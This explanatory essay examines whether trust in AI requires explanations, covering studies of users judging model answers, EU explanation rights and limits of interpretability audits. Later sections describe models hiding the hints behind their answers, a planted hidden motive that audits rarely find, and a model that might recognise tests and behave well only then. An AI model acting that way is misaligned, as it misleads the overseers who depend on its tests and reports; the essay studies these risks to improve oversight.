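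A loop can turn a slight bias into a strong one. Suppose that each round has a 2 per cent chance of turning an unusual scene into a stock one, and a 0.5 per cent chance of doing the reverse. If every scene starts out unusual, 2 per cent will be stock after one round and about 74 per cent after 100. The loops therefore show which way the models drift but greatly exaggerate how often a single picture is stock.

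Hintze thinks most of the drift comes from the training data, because it reflects what people like to photograph. The experiment can't confirm this, since the describing model may cause some of the drift by leaving out unusual details, such as the number of pages in the book, which the image generator then can't restore. Replacing the describing model with people would show how much of the drift remains. Lighthouses are also common in language models' stories, but this doesn't establish a shared cause, since the two kinds of model could have developed the tendency separately.

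### Whether pictures are easier to explain than text

Pictures generated by small convolutional networks are easier to explain than text generated by language models. Kamb and Ganguli can use a formula to predict most of an individual picture, including its mistakes, from the starting noise and the training data, without examining the network's weights. Researchers have no comparable formula for the sentences a language model writes.

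That advantage has not carried over to large generators, in which attention, a text encoder and guidance all affect the result. Researchers explain these generators' pictures much as they explain text, using maps and features that they still have to test by intervention. The tests can be easier than for text, because one seed fixes all the noise and some errors, such as a wrong time on a clock, are simple to measure. But a picture has no equivalent of a single next word, so an explanation of why a watch is silver may not explain why it is on a wooden table.

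A fair comparison would test explanations of text and of pictures on new cases, with the random draws held fixed. For text, researchers would predict how the probabilities of particular words change when they delete a word from the prompt or switch off a feature. For pictures, they would predict which regions change and how. They would then compare these predictions with those of a simple alternative, such as a guess from the prompt or the linear filter. If explanations of pictures improved on the alternative by much more than explanations of text did, in both small and large models, that would be good reason to think pictures are easier to explain.

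## Whether trust requires an explanation

People may want explanations for different purposes. A student who uses a model's answer wants to know whether it is right, a customer refused credit by an automated system wants to know what to challenge, and a company about to release a model wants to know how it will behave in situations that nobody has tested. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for the others.

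Trust helps users only if it is well placed. Someone who accepts every answer will be wrong as often as the model is. A useful explanation makes people accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, so the best studies measure both.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people and models can tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones. In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its usual explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to tokens, which the participants could not see.

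On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgment, the models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the people scored about 0.6. The models contained information that separated right answers from wrong ones, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to people.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Their score for spotting wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

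The wording did help when it matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked out the cases in which uncertain wording went with low model confidence and confident wording with high confidence, and people judged the answers in those cases more accurately. The wording indicated how likely an answer was to be right, which is different from giving a reason for it. It did not help people answer the questions themselves, probably because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

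### Reasons, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, and showed them responses attributed to a fictional model called Theta. ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, had written the responses. Half of the answers were wrong. Each participant saw some answers with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

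| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong. People often accepted wrong answers even with nothing to support them, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

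Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Forty-five people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so worse ones might not have helped.

Some explanations contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. Only three explanations were contradictory, so other differences between the questions may have affected the result. But it suggests that an explanation can help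 when it contains something the reader can check. If better models produce fewer contradictions, their remaining errors may be harder to notice.

### Arguments for and against an answer

In the newest of these studies, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose people who could follow an explanation but probably not check the answer. They gave school leavers problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were 25 people in each group:

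| What the group saw with each answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

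In Palod and colleagues' study, chains of thought improved people's judgments as much as two-sided explanations did. They raised the acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left the acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't support the paper's harsher conclusion that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. The group that saw no explanation had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted, at 47.3 per cent. Only the one-sided argument raised the acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points, while two-sided explanations lowered it by 7. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so both differences could easily be chance.

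More worryingly, people said that the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the chain of thought. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written those arguments after seeing the answer, so they could not have recorded how DeepSeek-R1 reached it. When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers, although half of all the answers in the study were wrong.

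These experiments tested whether persuasive text helps people notice errors. None used explanations known to be faithful, and a true account of what produced an answer might help more. If users learned that a model had picked an answer because the prompt mentioned a professor's opinion, they would have good reason to check that answer. But a faithful explanation could also describe a process that users cannot judge.

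### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Researchers who propose ways to explain AI seldom test whether people understand the explanations. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI of every kind. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had tested an explanation on people. A news page from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work, gives the number as 126.

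The true share is probably higher. The researchers read only papers that used one of their search phrases, so they would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned, for example, "a study with 40 nurses". Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, but even in that review, only one in five of the 300 papers had tested its method with users.

Some of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many others only asked participants whether they found the method explainable. Their replies may mean little, since people in the study by Palod and colleagues gave their highest ratings to arguments written by a model that had not produced the answer.

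### What European law requires

Someone affected by a decision may have a right to an explanation whether or not it would improve trust. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the leading case. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit too poor. When she asked for the reasons, she received information suggesting that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and another court then asked what the company had to tell her.

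In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a woman could demand that a company explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in making a decision about her. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, because she needs it to give her side and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it.

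The judgment also suggests that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The ruling concerns decisions that a system makes without a person. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which sets out a right to explanation, also covers decisions that people make using the output of a high-risk system. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association. If a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role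 of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

### When Article 86 applies

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records that the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's guide *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Omnibus kept 2 August 2026 as the Act's general application date. But the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August 2026.

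A company could dispute this by arguing that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, because the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. Article 86 would then have nothing to apply to. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them is also postponed, so even if the right already applies, people may not know they have a reason to use it. The GDPR right does not depend on any of these dates.

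### Whether a language model could meet the standard

Suppose a lender gives a language model a customer's bank statements and a letter about her circumstances, and the model refuses the loan. The lender could ask the model for its reasons and pass them on. The reasons would probably be short and clear, but the GDPR requires the lender to explain the principles "actually applied". Models often change their answers because of a hint and leave the hint out of their written reasoning, so the lender couldn't assume the model's account was true. An attribution graph would be closer to what happened in the model, but a list of several hundred features is not concise.

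The court's suggestion is more practical, because the lender can change one fact at a time and run the model again. Suppose the model refuses the loan in 95 of 100 runs when the customer's monthly income is 1,800 euros, but in only 20 of 100 when it is 2,200. The lender can truthfully tell the customer that a higher income would probably have changed the result. She can use this explanation, and the lender can produce it without knowing how the model works internally.

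Changing facts in a loan application to see what alters the model's decision works less well when the facts affect it in combination. A higher income might help only if the applicant's letter also mentions a permanent job. Ten facts that could each be true or false give 1,024 combinations to try, and the letter's tone and style are hard to vary separately. Repeating the same application may also show that the model refuses it in 60 runs out of 100. An honest explanation would then have to say that the result depended partly on chance, and the lender would find the decision hard to defend.

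Article 86 may be easier to satisfy if a person makes the decision. The lender could explain that the model summarised the application and that an employee refused it because the applicant's income was below a published limit. But if the employee simply follows the model's recommendation, the main elements of the decision are whatever led to that recommendation, and the lender still has the same problem.

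An explanation of a language model's output could therefore meet either standard in some cases, mainly by drawing on experiments with the model's inputs. Most outputs fall outside both laws because they have no legal effects.

### What looking inside a model adds before release

Developers can study a model's activations for evidence that users and customers never see. This internal evidence helped Anthropic investigate Claude's Russian replies and the calculator result it ignored. In both cases, people had already noticed the odd behaviour, so they knew what they were trying to explain.

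The decision to release a model also depends on faults that nobody has noticed, and these are much harder to find this way. Even when they could read descriptions of the model's activations, AI agents found the motive that researchers had planted in Claude 3.5 Haiku in at most 15 per cent of attempts.

A search with that success rate gives little reassurance when it finds nothing. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden motive, and that a search finds it 15 per cent of the time when it exists and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a hidden motive falls only from 10 per cent to 8.6 per cent. Repeating the search would help, but less so if every attempt misses the same things. Current methods also leave part of a model's computation unexplained, so a feature may be present even if an autoencoder doesn't find it.

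### Why opacity might be a danger in itself

Amodei argues that people are right to be alarmed by how little developers understand their systems. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Can We Break Open AI’s Black Box?* quotes his 2025 essay, where he calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". It is dangerous because nobody can predict when a system will stop behaving well without knowing why it does so now.

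Amodei's claim is too strong as history. Engineers built steam engines for about a century before anyone had a good theory of how heat does work, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers found out how it relieves pain. But the engineers knew what each valve and piston was for because they had designed them, whereas nobody designed the parts of a language model. Amodei's argument is stronger if it rests on that difference.

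Opacity may also be avoidable. The same article quotes the researcher Bryon Aragam, who believes that even the largest neural network could be designed to be interpretable from the start. If he is right, developers who release opaque models are choosing to do so, and could reasonably be expected to justify that choice. So far, researchers have built interpretable networks only for tasks much simpler than those leading models perform.

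### The argument from tested performance

People who think trust doesn't require an explanation can point to medicine. In a clinical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive a drug or a placebo, then compare the results. If the patients who took the drug do better, doctors have good reason to prescribe it even if nobody knows how it works.

A convincing explanation can even do harm when no trial has tested it. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The reasoning was sensible, and the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats. But a large trial found that patients who took two of these drugs were more likely to die than those who took a placebo.

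People trust human experts without knowing how their brains reach decisions. A surgeon earns trust through exams, supervised practice and a record of results. Asking the surgeon for reasons helps, but people's explanations of their own choices can be false too. By this argument, a model that performs well in enough realistic tests has earned the same kind of trust.

Tests also give numbers, which explanations of language models rarely do. If a model passes every one of a set of independent tests, a standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit on how often it fails:

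> highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests passed

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. That may be good enough for writing adverts, but a model that has a million conversations a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

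### When conditions change

The rule assumes that the tests resemble the way people will use the model. Suppose a model answers 99 per cent of routine questions correctly but only 60 per cent of unusual ones. It will score about 97 per cent on a test in which 5 per cent of the questions are unusual, but it will be right only about 80 per cent of the time if half of users' questions are unusual.

In medicine, too, test results may not hold under new conditions. A drug that works in adults may harm children, so regulators ask for further trials and monitor drugs after approval. But the human body changes slowly, while people constantly find new uses for a language model and developers often replace one version with another. Tests of the old version are weaker evidence about the new one, just as a trial of one drug is weaker evidence about a modified drug.

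Knowing how something works helps people decide which changes to worry about. If doctors know that the kidneys remove a drug from the blood, they can expect trouble in patients with kidney disease before anyone has tested the drug on them. A partial explanation of a model can help in the same way. DeepMind's researchers, for instance, could tell from the question-mark feature that their detector might fail on a harmful request phrased as a question.

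The comparison with human experts is also weaker than it looks. Doctors have different training and make different mistakes, so a second opinion can catch a mistake. If a thousand clinics use the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and asking the model again at another clinic would not reveal it.

### When a model can recognise a test

Software, unlike a pill, can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and kept emissions low only during them. The cars would have passed any number of these tests. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

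Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could acquire a similar habit from training without anyone intending it, for example if training penalised bad behaviour only on prompts that looked like tests. If the model could recognise a test, the results would show only how it behaves when tested, and the rule of thumb would no longer give an upper limit on how often it fails in use. The comparison with medicines is weakest here, and evidence from inside the model could be most valuable.

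A researcher could look for a pattern in the activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations, suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. A large change would be a serious warning that the model may behave well because it recognizes tests. No change would be less informative, because the researcher might have chosen the wrong pattern or missed another that serves the same function. Suppressing the pattern could also make the model behave worse simply by damaging it, so the researcher would need to suppress random patterns of the same size for comparison.

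Developers can reduce the problem without looking inside the model, much as the road tests did for diesel cars. They can build tests from real requests, which are harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use, and keep checking its behaviour after release. But they can't safely test for rare, catastrophic behaviour in real conditions, because the first failure might be the disaster they were trying to prevent.

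### What would settle it

Research on users still lacks an experiment that compares true explanations with false ones. Researchers could train a model to rely on a known cue, such as an expert's opinion in the prompt. One group of users would see explanations that named the cue, another would see equally fluent explanations that did not, and a third would see only a well-calibrated probability that the answer was right. If the probability helped as much as the true explanations did, users would need reliable measures of confidence more than explanations.

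A good test of an explanation is whether it helps people affected by automated decisions to challenge the faulty ones. Researchers could plant errors in some decisions, give half of the applicants an explanation, and count how many people in each group contested faulty and sound decisions. An explanation that increased both equally would encourage complaints without helping people to identify mistakes.

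Researchers could test whether developers need to look inside a model before trusting it. They could give two teams the same set of models, some harmless and some trained to misbehave only in conditions that ordinary tests don't cover. Both teams would have the same time and computing budget and could use any test of behaviour, but only the second could also examine the models' activations. If the second team approved fewer dangerous models without rejecting more harmless ones, a developer who relied on tests alone would have missed problems that examining the activations could have helped find. If both teams did equally well on models trained in many different ways, the case for trusting tested performance would be much stronger.
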